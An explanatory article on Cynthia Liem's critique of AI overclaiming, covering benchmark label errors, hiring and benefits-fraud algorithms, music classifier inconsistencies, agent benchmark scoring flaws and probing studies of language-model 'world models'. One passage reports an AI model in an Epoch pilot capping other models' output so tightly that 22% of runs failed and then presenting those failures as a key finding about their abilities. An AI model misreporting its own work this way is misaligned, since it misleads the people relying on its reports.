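# Cynthia Liem's critique of AI hype and overclaiming

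## Who is Cynthia Liem, and what does she object to in claims about AI?

Cynthia Liem is a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology and a concert pianist. She studies whether systems that learn from data do what their makers think they do. She publicly criticizes the AI field for overclaiming, or saying more about what a system can do, or is, than the evidence supports. Her work on the subject includes an experiment on music classifiers and a 2024 position paper, written with colleagues, against unscientific claims of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can handle many kinds of tasks. In the abstract for *Working as intended*, a November 2023 lecture at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e), she acknowledged impressive developments in AI and promised examples of AI that seems successful until someone examines it properly.

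Liem studied computer science in Delft and, at the same time, classical piano at the Royal Conservatoire in The Hague. She then earned a doctorate in music information retrieval, the computer analysis and search of music. A Google scholarship supported her research, and she interned there several times. CPDP's conference biography, *Cynthia Liem*, also lists Bell Labs and Philips Research.

Her background in music explains much of her later criticism. In *Reducing blind spots*, a July 2025 interview on ict-research.nl, she complained that music services designed for pop have no proper place for several recordings of the same classical work. A pop listener may take them for near-duplicates, but a professional wants to hear how they differ. She also pointed out that many automated classifiers learn from annotations that treat a major key as a sign of happiness, which isn't always true. A program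 could reproduce those annotations perfectly and still be wrong about the music. As for Google, she found that industry had the infrastructure for this kind of work but few incentives to look for its own blind spots, and she gave this as a reason for choosing a university.

### How a model gets its score

Liem, Langer and colleagues (2018), in *Psychology Meets Machine Learning*, explain to readers from both fields how developers usually train and test a model. Developers collect many examples, each with an input *x* (such as a photograph) and a correct answer, or label, *y*. They choose a model, a mathematical function *f* with adjustable numbers. A training algorithm changes those numbers step by step to shrink the gap between the model's answers and the labels. For a simple linear model, the gap might be the sum of squared errors, Σ(*f*(*x*) − *y*)². Because a model can fit the quirks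 of its training examples, developers hold some examples back as a test set, and researchers report the model's performance on that set.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with one scoring rule that many groups use to rank their models. The 2012 ImageNet challenge was a benchmark for image recognition. *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them* (Liem and Panichella, 2020) describes it as having more than 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for use during development and 100,000 for the final test, each with one of a thousand labels. A model's answer counts as correct if the label is its first guess (top-1 accuracy) or among its first five (top-5 accuracy).

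This arithmetic works the same way whether the numbers stand for petal lengths, credit scores or diagnoses, so people have to decide whether predicting *y* from *x* makes sense. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they study constructs, which are qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or the mood of a song. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct its users claim it captures.

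For example, an employer might want to know whether applicants can program, but ask them in an interview how they behave in a conflict. Even if two interviewers give every applicant identical marks, so the measurement is consistent, the employer has learned nothing about whether the applicants can program.

Liem and her co-authors contrast psychology and machine learning with an invented example. A psychologist might report that conscientiousness predicts the rating that a personnel adviser gives an applicant. A machine learning researcher might train a neural network to predict the same rating from portrait photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, and report an average error of 0.3 on the test set, against 0.4 for a simpler model. The second result is a valid comparison of two models, but it doesn't show whether a face should predict the rating, or whether the rating has much to do with job performance.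 They conclude in the chapter that machine learning researchers "hardly ever" question whether the label matches what it is supposed to measure.

### Scoring, working and understanding

Saying "the system is good" can mean that it scored well, that it works in real use, or that it understands what it is dealing with. Liem was distinguishing these claims well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the ImageNet paper is the clearest early example.

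Liem and Panichella ran four well-known image models, each with a top-5 accuracy above 90%, on the 50,000 development images. All four models missed the official label on 2,269 of these, or 4.5%. In one image labeled "bucket", all four predicted "baseball" with full confidence, and the baseball is the more conspicuous object. "Laptop" and "notebook" were separate categories, and the models mixed them up 114 times. The standard software had cropped one picture of a kneepad to a blank white patch. In such cases the fault lay largely with the oracle, software testers' term for whatever determines whether an output is correct. To that extent, the benchmark understated how well the models performed.

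The benchmark could also overstate how well systems performed. More than 100 of its thousand categories were dog breeds, a far larger share than dogs make up of what people see in daily life. The scoring rule counted mistaking a miniature poodle for a standard poodle as just as wrong as mistaking it for a beer bottle. Top-5 accuracy ignored confidence, so a system that was 99% sure every picture showed a triceratops could get full marks if the right label was among its other four guesses. Liem and Panichella concluded that for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars, a system with 100% top-1 accuracy on this benchmark "should not exist at all". Some pictures show several things but the benchmark accepts only one, so a system with a perfect score has learned to treat ambiguous scenes as unambiguous.

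That is a strong argument against reading a score as proof of fitness for the road, but it rests on the benchmark's design, and the two researchers did not observe a car failing. They are less clear about understanding. They use the phrase "true visual understanding for safety-critical applications" without defining it, which treats the second and third claims as one. A lane-keeping system might be safe without understanding roads in any rich sense, and a person who understands roads very well may drive badly. The 2018 chapter also called human-like understanding "still problematic" for learning algorithms, a judgement about the systems of that time.

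In 2021, Liem blamed competition for the field's failure to check such things routinely. In *'Resilience should not be an excuse for demanding even more'*, an interview with Delft's university paper, Delta, she called the AI field "hysterically oversubscribed". She said researchers who follow the pressure to publish will find a problem interesting only if it calls for a new and more complex algorithm. Someone who starts from the original problem, often a social one, asks less exciting questions, such as whether the data suit an algorithm at all, or whether a ten-year-old technique would work and be easier to understand. Finding that no new algorithm is needed can help a client, but it does little for a researcher's publication list. Liem was speaking from experience and gave no figures on how often researchers build needlessly complex algorithms, but her account is plausible and doesn't require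 anyone to be dishonest.

### Algorithms that screen job applicants

Her own example in that interview was a project with organisational psychologists who wanted to use AI for job applications, the collaboration behind the 2018 chapter. The project was partly inspired by research competitions in which teams used online videos to predict how people would judge a speaker's personality and whether they would invite the speaker to a job interview. The labels were people's first impressions, so a model could score well even if first impressions don't identify good employees.

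In the chapter, Liem and colleagues presented an example of a screening system designed to be understandable to hiring staff without technical training. They reported the case in favour, that algorithms may avoid the failings of human judgement and lead to more diverse workplaces. They also warned that biased data may do most harm to applicants from groups that rarely appear in historical records. According to Alice & Eve's profile *Cynthia Liem*, she has illustrated this with Amazon's recruiting tool, which classified mostly men as likely to succeed because the company's earlier software developers were mostly men.

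By March 2023 Liem had become more categorical. Van den Beukel (2023), in *Panel discussion on racism in AI*, reports that she told students in Amsterdam she sometimes turns down proposals for "some predictive algorithms I don't want to develop", meaning algorithms that screen applicants. She doubted that anyone could make such an algorithm neutral, because people have prejudices and a system that records how they select candidates will record those too. She did not want AI development to stop, and thought the technology could help make discrimination visible.

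Neutrality is a strict standard, and human recruiters fail it too. An employer has to choose between an imperfect algorithm and imperfect people, and only comparing them can show which treats applicants better. Liem offered no such comparison on the panel. Her refusal is a judgement about what she is willing to build. The point about evidence is narrower and harder to dispute. When the labels record past selections, a high test score shows that the algorithm's output matches those selections.

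### The childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials stopped parents' benefits or demanded the money back, often over small faults in their paperwork. The officials used software to help decide whose paperwork to examine. State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen gave the official account of that software in a letter to the Dutch parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

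Between April 2013 and November 2019, the benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which new or changed applications its staff should check by hand. Analysts and enforcement staff proposed indicators from past experience. The model then used examples of correct and incorrect applications, which the office regularly added to, to calculate which indicators and cut-off values best predicted an incorrect one. It found correlations, and nobody established causes beforehand. The model also combined indicators. For example, two people registered at one address might be a parent and child or two adults without children, so the model considered the number of residents together with the number of children. Because of these combinations, van Huffelen could not tell parliament how much any single indicator had added to a risk score. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications as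 capacity allowed and made every decision on entitlement.

Those decisions made a high score dangerous. Until October 2019 staff applied the rules so strictly that a family could lose the whole benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. If the office also attributed the debt to intent or gross negligence, which it often did on weak grounds, it refused a personal repayment plan. Some families could end up below the subsistence level.

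Income was one of the indicators. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021) reported findings by the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, along with the tax office's defence that there was "a statistical link between income size and the chance of a wrongful application". That link may well have existed in the office's records, but it is weak evidence of fraud, because a form with a mistake in it also counts as a wrongful application, and the office decided through its own checks which applications were wrongful.

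Liem was the first technical expert to explain the scandal's algorithms in Trouw, according to PublicSpaces' *Cynthia Liem*, a conference biography. Her slides for an October 2023 talk, *Wat is werkelijk relevant?* ("What is really relevant?"), begin with how files were labelled. "Good" files had long gone unchecked. "Bad" files came from various sources, some of them dubious, including the tax authority's register of fraud signals. The scorecard was inspired by credit scoring, and she asked whether a bad customer in that sense is the same as a bad file. Error and fraud were conflated, and the results fed back into the system. She summed up the outcome as "working as intended", a phrase programmers use to dismiss a bug report.

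The Tweede Kamer letter supports much of this. The office trained the first version on cases from the register's predecessor, although van Huffelen said staff had checked and corrected them. The office also manually reviewed every application from people on a separate watch list, and the conclusions went back into the training data. But according to the letter, investigators who pursued whole groups of parents through their childcare providers did not use the model, and the harshness came from officials and the rules they applied. The case is an example of doubtful labels in a setting where being selected could ruin people. It is not an example of a model that scored well but failed in practice, because the letter gives no accuracy figure.

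In the ict-research.nl interview, Liem described her part in explaining the algorithms as "quite confrontational". Given the information available to the technologist, she said, "I might have made the same choices for the underlying risk analysis model." This uncomfortable admission from a specialist in validity strengthens her case. If the design looked reasonable to a competent computer scientist, hiring better programmers would not have been enough. Someone also had to know how a file came to be "bad" and what officials would do to the family concerned.

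## Can a system score well in tests and still not measure what it claims to?

Liem had a better test case in music than in the childcare scandal for what happens when high-scoring systems are used outside the lab. Copyright stops researchers from sharing most commercial recordings, so AcousticBrainz, an open music database, asked volunteers to analyse their own files with free software and upload only the resulting numbers. Some of these numbers are direct measurements of the sound. Others come from classifiers, small machine learning models that take these measurements as input and give each recording a confidence between 0 and 1 for labels such as "jazz", "happy" or "danceable".

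The classifiers had performed well in the lab, and the AcousticBrainz website published their accuracy. *Can't trust the feeling?* (Liem and Mostert, 2020) examined the classifiers' output on 1,805,912 submissions from the public. Liem and Mostert had neither the audio nor correct labels, so they could not calculate accuracy and instead looked for outputs that could not all be right.

### Classifiers that should agree

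Psychologists often check a measure of something unobservable by seeing whether it relates to other measures as theory predicts. AcousticBrainz made this easy, because it ran three genre classifiers, known as Dortmund, Rosamerica and Tzanetakis, on every recording. If all three recognise jazz, a recording with a high jazz confidence from one should tend to get a high jazz confidence from the others. Liem and Mostert calculated these correlations:

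| Genre | Dortmund and Rosamerica | Dortmund and Tzanetakis | Rosamerica and Tzanetakis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | .22 | .08 | .02 |
| Rock | .24 | −.06 | −.07 |
| Pop | .11 | −.05 | .06 |

A correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line, and near 0 when they have almost no linear relationship. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one set that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. For Rosamerica and Tzanetakis on jazz, that share is 0.04%, so one classifier's jazz confidence was practically useless for guessing the other's. The −.07 for rock means that recordings with higher "rock" confidence from one classifier tended, very slightly, to have lower confidence from the other. All these correlations are statistically significant, but with 1.8 million submissions almost any nonzero correlation would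 be.

Two accurate measures of jazz would have to correlate strongly. No two of these three classifiers did, so at most one of them can have measured jazz well on this collection. The figures don't show which one, if any.

Differences in training data and labels may explain part of the gap. They might lower a correlation to .6, but it is hard to see how they could lower it to .02, the figure for jazz. The classifiers were trained on different collections and may have picked up different characteristics of the music. A classifier with a separate "metal" label could also reasonably give a loud guitar track less "rock" confidence than one without it.

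Liem and Mostert also tested looser expectations about mood. "Aggressive" and "not relaxed" correlated at .59, and "acoustic" and "not electronic" at .58, so the method could find agreement where it existed. "Happy" and "not sad" correlated at only .13. Each mood had its own yes-or-no classifier, so a recording could be labeled both happy and sad. In the psychologist James Russell's model of emotion, happiness and sadness lie at opposite ends of a scale from pleasant to unpleasant. But music may not fit that model, and they cite findings that sad music does not necessarily make listeners sad. The low correlation could therefore come from poor classifiers or from a poor assumption that happy music is not sad.

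### Recordings that should get the same answer twice

Volunteers had submitted 299,097 recordings more than once, for a total of 941,018 submissions. They might have used differently compressed files or different versions of the software, but the outputs for the same recording should barely change.

Liem and Mostert measured how much the confidences varied among submissions of one recording. They also measured how much the labels alone varied, using normalised entropy, which is −Σ*p* log *p* divided by the logarithm of the number of possible labels, where *p* is the share of submissions that got a given label. This is 0 if every submission gets the same label and 1 if the submissions split evenly among all the labels.

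By these measures the genre classifiers were stable, but they were heavily biased towards certain labels across the whole collection. The Dortmund classifier, for example, wrongly labelled many recordings electronic. A classifier that always answered "electronic" would be perfectly stable but useless. The gender classifier's confidences changed little between submissions, but they were so close to .5 that the label easily flipped between male and female.

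More strangely, the confidences clustered in narrow ranges. More than a quarter of the submissions (485,184) had a "relaxed" confidence between .805 and .815. For "electronic", 401,151 confidences fell between .972 and .982, and for "acoustic", 358,747 fell between .09 and .10. "Sad" had a smaller spike. It is hard to believe that a quarter of a large music collection is relaxed to almost exactly the same degree.

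Liem and Mostert looked for a cause by comparing the submissions in each spike with the 1,239,882 outside all of them. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the three large spikes, the distance was between .62 and .70 for the exact build of the analysis software and between .26 and .34 for the audio compression format. For genre, which they compared on a smaller set of recordings with known genres, it never exceeded .14. The music itself was therefore an unlikely cause, and the way volunteers had processed it was a more likely one. The "sad" spike fitted this pattern less well because recording length differed most there.

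The software versions used the same classifiers but differed in the earlier stage that turns sound into the numbers the classifiers receive. Researchers seldom mention this stage when they report accuracy. Testing with only one version of the software cannot reveal this kind of problem, however many recordings are tested.

The study could not establish what caused the spikes. Volunteers chose what to upload, and their software, file formats and musical tastes all varied at once. Without the audio, nobody could run the same recording through two versions of the software and compare the results. The study also gives no error rate, because it had no correct labels to count errors against. A 2016 evaluation that the two researchers cite offers some outside support, since several of the genre models generalised poorly to independently labelled collections. A related Delft thesis, *More than a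 feeling?*, also reports unexpected patterns in AcousticBrainz and Spotify data, but it uses some of the same material, so it is not a fully independent check.

Liem and Mostert said their paper was not meant as a criticism of AcousticBrainz. They thanked its developers for publishing enough detail for outsiders to find these problems. The same faults would have been much harder to find in a closed commercial service.

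### Testing without an answer key

The study draws on an idea from Bob Sturm, a music technology researcher who calls some music systems "horses". The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioners. Such a system gets the right answers by using irrelevant features that happen to correlate with them in the data. Sturm tests for this by altering a recording in ways that listeners would consider irrelevant. If the predicted genre changes, the system was using something other than what people mean by genre. Genre classifiers that seemed accurate had already proved sensitive to subtle changes of this kind.

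Software testers call the technique metamorphic testing. Suppose a tester doesn't know the sine of 1.2 but does know that sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*). If a program's results for 1.2 and π − 1.2 differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. Liem and Mostert described the resubmission test in much the same form on their conference poster, writing that classifying a recording should give the same result after one person's preprocessing as after another's. The volunteers had, in effect, run a huge metamorphic test without intending to. Passing such a test proves little, because a program that returns zero for every *x* also satisfies the sine rule.

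Testers need such tricks when they have no reliable oracle. In ordinary software, a tester can decide on the expected output independently of whoever wrote the program. In machine learning, the oracle is the data, as *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) puts it, and the data may misrepresent the problem. If a label is wrong, the model can learn the mistake and then be scored as correct for repeating it.

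In their ImageNet paper, Liem and Panichella looked for doubtful labels with a variant of differential testing, in which testers run the same input through several programs and investigate any disagreement. They treated four image models as experts and suspected the official label when all four rejected it. For example, all four classified a picture labelled "bucket" as a baseball. If all four had low confidence, perhaps the picture showed no clear object. "Velvet" was the hardest category. For 18 of its 50 images, no model had the label among its top five predictions. Velvet is a material, so a picture of it usually shows some other object too.

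That paper treated agreement among the models as evidence against the labels, whereas the music study treated disagreement among the classifiers as evidence against them. Both inferences need checking. The four image models had been trained on the same labelled pictures and came from only two design families, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Liem and Panichella accepted that a person would still have to judge whether a suspect label mattered.

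### Benchmarks for language models

Liem and Mostert studied small music classifiers that had each learned from a few hundred to a few thousand examples. They did not study large language models (LLMs), which learn from vastly more material and do far more than classify recordings. Extending their findings to LLMs depends on other people's research, and there is now plenty of it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson et al., 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarking's shortcomings and listed problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws, alongside poor incentives and the gaming of results.

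The most detailed survey of the problem is *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, searched for those that mentioned benchmarks and language models, and screened the results with an LLM. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed.

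Of the papers, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured that quality. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar qualities, roughly the check that exposed the jazz classifiers.

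These percentages are evidence of how carefully researchers justify their tests, not of how many tests are invalid, because a benchmark can be valid even if no one has argued that it is. The survey covered conferences only up to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Most of the papers were reviewed by only one expert. In a sample of 46 that received two reviews, agreement between reviewers was moderate, at .52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

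Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. But scores had dropped significantly when researchers tried new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some models had been trained on the original questions or close versions of them. Bean and colleagues were also less comfortable with using GSM8K scores to make claims about logical reasoning in general. Stretching a fair result in this way is overclaiming, even if the test itself has no fault.

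### Agents that pass by doing nothing

LLMs increasingly work as agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Benchmarks for agents look more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but they are harder to score because software has to check whether the agent actually finished the task.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks for AI agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had flaws in how they judged success, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts that let an agent succeed without the relevant skill. In τ-bench, for example, agents handle requests from simulated customers, and some airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The right response is to refuse and leave the booking alone. An agent that returned nothing also left the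 booking alone, so the benchmark counted that as a success. This agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

An agent could also score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overestimated how often agents wrote correct code by 31 percentage points because its checks missed too many cases. Zhu and colleagues also describe errors that lowered scores. Strict assumptions about answer formats reduced scores on one benchmark by 5.3%, and limits on how often agents could contact a simulated website made some tasks impossible. They chose their ten benchmarks partly for popularity, so these are benchmarks people quote, but seven in ten is not an estimate for agent benchmarks in general.

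More recently, Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found a subtler fault while using τ-bench. To check whether an agent has succeeded, the benchmark's scoring function resets the database, runs a reference solution and compares the two results. Its verdict is correct, but it leaves the database in the state the reference solution produced. Chen's own testing software checked the database again afterwards, and so credited the agent with the reference solution's work. Across 4,320 attempts, it recorded a success rate of 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and changed which agent ranked first.

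The benchmark's own software doesn't make this second check, so Chen's result is no reason to doubt the scores that software produces. But the result does show that a scoring fault can change how systems rank as well as inflate all their scores. Chen's remedy resembles metamorphic testing. It checks that an attempt that does nothing fails, that the reference solution passes, and that scoring the same attempt twice gives the same verdict. These and related checks caught 54 of 57 planted faults, although Chen could not apply the method to a second, independently built benchmark.

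Reviewers at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also graded three newly reviewed benchmarks as flawed and one as verified in October 2026. They lacked the information to judge four more, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Scores and real work

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Even an imperfect test can rank systems sensibly and register real progress, as school exams do for students. Researchers can check whether a benchmark does this by comparing its scores with how well the systems do tasks that people want done.

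*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six leading models did on the regular work of Epoch's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, judged by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The same two models led when Lee compared models on Epoch's index of many benchmarks in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points, Fable 5.1 scored 164 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162.

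So the same models led on the benchmarks and in the office work. This supports the scores only modestly, because comparing a few top models on 11 tasks at one organisation can't establish much about ranking. A single number also doesn't show how the leaders differ. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering.

The scores were a much less reliable guide to whether anyone could hand the work over to the models. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% did not mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned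 no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which is much the same error that Liem and others have found in human research.

Newer models did not close the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that then topped Epoch's index, and none met the employee standard. However, the 65% average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch had removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

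## Do patterns inside a language model show that it understands the world?

Besides scoring a model's answers on benchmarks, researchers can examine its latent representations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In October 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported finding a map of the world in these numbers inside Llama-2, a family of LLMs from Meta. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024), by Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, takes their report as its main target and argues that meaningful patterns inside a model are not evidence of AGI.

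Patrick Altmeyer did most of the experimental work for that paper. Its author statement credits him alone with the software, the data and the formal analysis. Liem worked on the methodology with him, supervised the project and obtained the funding. She also contributed to the original idea, the literature review and the editing, as did Andrew Demetriou and Antony Bartlett. Demetriou and Bartlett wrote the first draft with Altmeyer.

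### Reading a map out of a model

For *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) compiled six lists of names, each name with a known location or date. One list had 39,585 places around the world, and another had 37,539 historical figures with their years of death. The researchers fed each name to the model and saved the latent representation of the name's last word or word fragment at every layer, or stage, of the computation.

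They then fitted a linear probe, a simple regression that tries to predict some outside fact from a model's latent representations. For places, a matrix *Z* has one row per place, containing the thousands of numbers the model computed for its name. A second matrix, *Y*, has the latitude and longitude of each place. The probe is a table of weights, *W*, that turns a row of *Z* into two predicted coordinates. Ridge regression chooses the weights with this formula:

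*W* = (*Z*′*Z* + λ*I*)⁻¹*Z*′*Y*

*Z*′ is *Z* with its rows and columns swapped, and *I* is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula gives the *W* that minimises the squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Without that penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could memorise its training examples. The last step is to multiply the latent representations of held-back places by *W* and compare the predictions with the real coordinates. The language model doesn't change during this process, and nobody prompts it for a place's location.

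Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse than that. For the largest Llama-2 model, the probe scored .911 on places around the world and .835 on years of death, but only .359 on places in New York City. Larger models gave better maps, and more flexible, nonlinear probes improved the results little.

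*Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023) reproduces a post on X in which Gurnee announced "a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised Gurnee and Tegmark's paper in *muddles about models*. According to Marcus, they first wrote that LLMs learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In their revised abstract, they wrote that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model" and that the matter needed further investigation.

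Even the revised wording could lead readers to confuse three claims. A successful probe shows that the model contains information about location. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that this doesn't show the model uses the information to produce its answers. And a model might use the information without understanding geography in any richer sense.

### Maps, bonds and central bankers

Altmeyer and colleagues set out to show how easily a probe can find something meaningful. They took 4,217 places from Gurnee and Tegmark's list, all in the top ten countries in the FIFA football ranking. They added random noise to the coordinates, included 490 columns of random numbers, and passed everything through a small, untrained neural network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's 400 hidden neurons still produced a rough world map for 843 places that they had not used to train the probe.

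Altmeyer and colleagues' second example uses no neural network. Bond traders follow the yield curve, which plots the returns on government bonds against the time until repayment. The researchers applied principal component analysis, a routine statistical method that condenses many columns of data into a few weighted combinations that preserve as much of the variation as possible. For US Treasury bonds, the first combination closely tracked the average level of yields and the second tracked the slope of the curve, including their shifts around the 2008 financial crisis. This is unsurprising because the method builds its combinations from the yields themselves, and people had to recognise those combinations as "level" and "slope".

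An appendix also describes a small neural network that predicts US economic growth from bond yields. A probe on six of its neurons recovered the level and slope of the yields reasonably well, though only on the data used to fit the probe. One of the six neurons also slightly improved a simple statistical model of growth. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore accept that such patterns can be useful, but they object to calling them understanding.

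The third experiment comes closest to Gurnee and Tegmark's. FOMC-RoBERTa is a small language model tuned by other researchers to sort sentences from the US Federal Reserve into "hawkish" (favouring high interest rates), "dovish" and neutral. Altmeyer and colleagues fitted probes to its latent representations of these sentences to predict inflation and bond yields. The predictions generally improved towards the later layers, as they had in the earlier layers of Llama-2. But the probes did neither significantly better nor worse than simple forecasts based on each indicator's own past values.

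### Inflation in hawks

Altmeyer and colleagues tested whether those probes showed that FOMC-RoBERTa had learned some economics from central bankers' words. They assembled about ten sentences on each of four subjects: rising prices, falling prices, rising numbers of birds and falling numbers of birds. "Consumer prices are at all-time highs", for example, became "The number of hawks is at all-time highs". They reasoned that if the probe reflected an understanding of the economy, its inflation forecast should respond to the sentences about prices but not to those about birds.

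A probe returns a forecast for any list of numbers, so they needed a baseline. They gave the probe random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 instead of a sentence's latent representation. They averaged the forecasts for 1,000 random lists, repeated this 10,000 times and took the median of the averages. Then they subtracted this baseline from the forecast for each sentence.

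The probe's median inflation forecast was above the baseline for text about rising prices and below it for text about falling prices. It was also above the baseline for text about rising numbers of birds, such as hawks, and below it for text about falling numbers, though by less.

Altmeyer and colleagues call this a parrot test, after "stochastic parrots", a critical term for language models that reproduce patterns in text without understanding it. Their null hypothesis, the default explanation that researchers must rule out before accepting a stronger claim, was that the forecasts never differ from the baseline. If the forecasts respond to both prices and birds, the model may be just a parrot. If they respond only to prices, it may be more than that, although passing the test would not prove understanding. The researchers found some evidence that the forecasts differed from the baseline,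 but none that the model was more than a parrot.

The researchers acknowledge that ten sentences per group are too few to establish statistical significance. They wrote about half the sentences themselves. For the rest, they had ChatGPT generate candidates, sorted these by the probe's inflation forecast, and chose among them by hand. That is a reasonable way to look for counterexamples, but it makes the effect hard to measure because it could easily exaggerate how strongly the probe responds to birds in general.

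Another problem is that all the rising birds are hawks and all the falling ones are doves, and FOMC-RoBERTa's developers had tuned it to tell hawkish sentences from dovish ones. The bird sentences also contain central-banking phrases such as "back to target". So the probe may have responded to the rise or fall, to the word "hawk" or "dove", or to the central-banking phrases. Sentences about rising doves and falling hawks would help separate these explanations.

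The baseline also doesn't show how much forecasts vary among ordinary sentences, such as ones about football or cooking. When random numbers centred on zero go through a linear probe, their effects cancel out on average and leave only the probe's constant term, which gives a fixed reference point. If sentences about football or cooking move the forecast just as far, the shift for birds is not unusual.

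The fault may also lie in the probe rather than the model. The probe was trained only on Federal Reserve sentences, so its training never required it to distinguish prices from birds. FOMC-RoBERTa might represent "rising" and "about birds" separately, and a probe that had learned to detect only "rising" would still fail. The test is therefore good evidence that this probe does not specifically detect inflation, which is enough to undermine a claim of understanding that rests on the probe. It is much weaker evidence about what FOMC-RoBERTa can represent, and almost no evidence about what larger models can. Altmeyer, Liem and colleagues (2025) released their code and data in *Software and data underlying the publication*, so anyone can try the test on a larger model.

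### What the untrained network leaves out

The untrained network had an advantage over Llama-2, because its input included the coordinates, while Llama-2 receives only a name such as "Los Angeles". Altmeyer and colleagues gave the coordinates and the noise equal weight, but the noise typically amounted to about five degrees or less. The probe mostly had to undo a random mixing of numbers that already contained the answer.

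To address this difference, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a network has learned a world model only if an equally simple function cannot read that model directly from the input. The untrained network fails this test because a linear regression could find the coordinates directly from its input.

Altmeyer and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that Llama-2's training text included Wikipedia and so very probably contained coordinates, or words that correlate with them. But a model can get that information from the text only through training, which their experiment skipped. The untrained network is a good rebuttal to the view that a successful probe is enough to show understanding, but not to the claim that Llama-2 learned where places are. Models also may not need to read coordinates to learn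 this. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), researchers trained a model on descriptions of places' relative positions. A nonlinear probe could then predict the absolute positions of places it hadn't been trained on.

A better control for Llama-2 is to ask how much geography a much simpler learner gets from text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. They ignore context and word order. Barenholtz also tried fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between places or people with the same name. These are the results for the items that had such an article vector:

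| What the probe reads | *R*², latitude | *R*², longitude | Median error for places | *R*², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | .48 | .55 | 3,480 km | .54 |
| Wikipedia article vector | .79 | .79 | 2,448 km | .80 |
| Llama-2, smallest version | .89 | .90 | 758 km | .82 |

So a large part of the map is available from simple word associations. A probe can also get a high *R*² without much of a map. Someone who knew only each place's country, and always guessed the average position of places there, would score about .96 on the full list of places. Gurnee and Tegmark had worried about this. When they withheld whole countries from the probe, it tended to put those countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position, which they considered weak evidence of a real map. Barenholtz withheld whole continents, and every probe did worse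 than guessing the average position.

But Llama-2's latent representations contain more than country labels. The median error for Llama-2 was less than a third of that for the article vectors. After Barenholtz removed all the country information that a linear method could find in Llama-2's representations, a new probe could still partly order places within countries, with correlations of about .55 for latitude and .53 for longitude. Barenholtz concludes only that successful probes cannot establish that LLMs have world models, not that LLMs lack them.

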